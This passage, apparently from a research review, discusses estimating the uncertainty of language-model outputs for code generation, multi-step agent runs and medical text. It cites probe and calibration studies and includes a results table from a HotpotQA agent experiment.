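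Automatic grading also makes it easier to train predictors for code than for most other tasks. In the master's thesis *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation*, Klassert (2026) trained probes on the hidden states of four open-weight models. The best AUROC on LiveCodeBench, a set of algorithmic problems, was 0.90. The probes transferred partly to other tasks and kinds of programming, but accuracy fell on real software projects by an amount that depended on the setting. Klassert deliberately excluded consistency scores, and the models and problems differ from those in the other studies, so the 0.90 is not evidence that probes predict errors better than methods that run the code.

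The thesis also tried to locate errors within programs already known to be wrong. In the best setting, the three lines the probe ranked as most suspicious included a faulty one 81% of the time. A consistency score for a whole program doesn't show which lines are faulty, although a developer could look at the inputs on which the sampled programs disagree.

### Errors that spread through an agent's run

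Suppose an agent makes 30 model calls to book a trip. Comparing ten complete runs takes 300 calls, and the builder has to reset the calendar and the bookings after each run. The builder can't repeat some actions, such as a payment, just to measure agreement. The agent could instead sample ten candidates for each action and carry out only one, which avoids repeating side effects but still takes 300 calls.

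Comparing actions is also harder than comparing sentences. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, point out that whether two actions are equivalent depends on their consequences for the task. For example, two delete commands that differ by one character may remove different files, only one of which is backed up, while two differently worded searches may return the same page.

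Sampling only the final answer takes less computation, but it can miss errors made earlier in the run. If an agent looking for a politician's birthplace opens a page about someone else with the same name, every sample of the final answer will rely on that page, and all of them may give the same wrong town. A computer-use agent that misreads a button on the screen has the same problem, because its later reasoning can be sound and still start from a false premise.

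An alternative is to estimate confidence in each step and multiply the estimates, but Lin, Lan and colleagues prove that calibrated steps do not guarantee a calibrated run. For example, suppose a task has ten steps, each of which succeeds in 95% of runs, and a run succeeds only if every step does. If the steps are independent, about 60% of runs succeed. If the same runs fail at every step, 95% succeed, and if no run fails at more than one step, only 50% do. A constant confidence of 0.95 is perfectly calibrated for each step in all three cases, but the product is always about 0.60. When agents can retry a failed step, the relationship is more complicated still, because a run can succeed despite the failure.

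The main experiment used Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a 2024 model, as an agent that could search for pages and then answer. It attempted 300 HotpotQA questions in at most six steps each and got 66% right. After each step, it stated how likely its final answer was to be correct. The table shows how well this and other scores predicted whether the final answer was correct, over all 954 steps. Calibration is measured by expected calibration error (ECE), calculated from the scores at every step.

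| Score | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Stated chance of success | 0.591 | 0.125 |
| Stated chance, recalibrated on graded runs | 0.588 | 0.028 |
| Product of stated step confidences | 0.630 | 0.084 |
| Number of steps so far | 0.562 | 0.046 |
| Position in the run and its total length | 0.645 | 0.097 |

The agent's confidence predicted errors little better than the number of steps did. With 300 runs, an AUROC in this range has a standard error of roughly 0.03, so several of these differences could be due to chance. Graded runs from the same task did not improve the ranking. They appeared to improve calibration considerably, although the interval for the recalibrated score extends to 0.133.

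Total run length, in the last row, is not a usable predictor because it is known only after the run ends. It had the highest AUROC because it was closely tied to the outcome. The agent succeeded in 77% of the 201 runs that took three steps, but in only 13% of the 15 that reached the limit. Researchers who score finished runs with a measure that grows with length could easily mistake this effect for good error prediction.

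The agent also went from underconfident at early steps to overconfident at late ones, a shift hidden by averaging over all steps. Lin, Lan and colleagues extended the experiments to four models in total, including a frontier model, and to runs of up to 50 steps in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. Again, the agents' stated confidence was not consistently a better predictor than the step count.

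None of these experiments measured agreement between samples, because the researchers recorded each run only once. They therefore do not show how much accuracy a consistency score loses on agents, or how much of that accuracy task knowledge could restore. The same paper also surveys and classifies 120 studies. In that survey, sampling and consistency methods appear 18 times for retrieving documents, but only four times for planning and twice for using tools.

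Some surveyed methods use disagreement within a run instead of comparing complete runs. UProp, by Duan and others, samples alternative decisions at each step and adds up the uncertainty from each decision. Donaldson and others combine disagreement among samples with the model's self-evaluation at the planning, checking and writing stages, then use a probabilistic network to estimate which stage caused a failure. The builder has to describe how the stages depend on one another, which takes task knowledge that isn't needed to compare short answers.

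Even with an accurate estimate of risk, what an agent should do depends on the consequences of failure. With a 30% chance of failing, an agent drafting an email can continue and let the user check the draft, but an agent about to make an irreversible payment has reason to stop and ask.

### Medicine and systems in use

Software developers can check a predictor against tests, but medicine rarely has an equally clear standard. The result closest to medicine in Bouchard and colleagues' study comes from 100 questions about nerves in the human body. Results varied little between the four categories of the science and geography set. Claim scores therefore seem to have worked about as well for nerves as for mountains, with an average AUROC of 0.69. This suggests the general method carried over to anatomy without medical knowledge. But a language model graded the claims against Wikipedia, so the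 result is weak evidence of how physicians would judge advice on a patient.

A medical text may also need a different way of combining claim scores. Bouchard and colleagues found that the average score predicted the share of correct facts better than the lowest score. Using the lowest score reduced correlations by 0.10 to 0.17 on average. But in a discharge letter, one wrong dose can matter more than twenty correct details. The researchers suggest that the lowest score may suit high-risk uses, where the aim is to flag any doubtful claim.

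Lin, Lan and colleagues cite two medical studies relevant to repeated errors. In one, a panel of specialist models with a consistency check was better calibrated on medical questions because the specialists' errors were more independent than those of several copies of one general model. In the other, reordering contradictory biomedical documents could change the answer, so shuffling the documents between samples may help for the same reason as shuffling multiple-choice options.

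The long-text, code and agent experiments all used benchmarks, not products with users. *Code Is More Than Text* leaves the effect on human review and on agents' decisions to future work. Deployed systems can also fail for reasons outside the model. Lin, Lan and colleagues describe a study of safety-critical deployment by Zhang and others, who found that outdated data, unclear handovers to people and coordination delays contributed more than model error to several failures. A consistency score would probably miss the outdated data, since every sample would draw on the same source. Checking when the data was last updated would catch it, but only if the builder knows which data the task depends on and how quickly it goes out of date.
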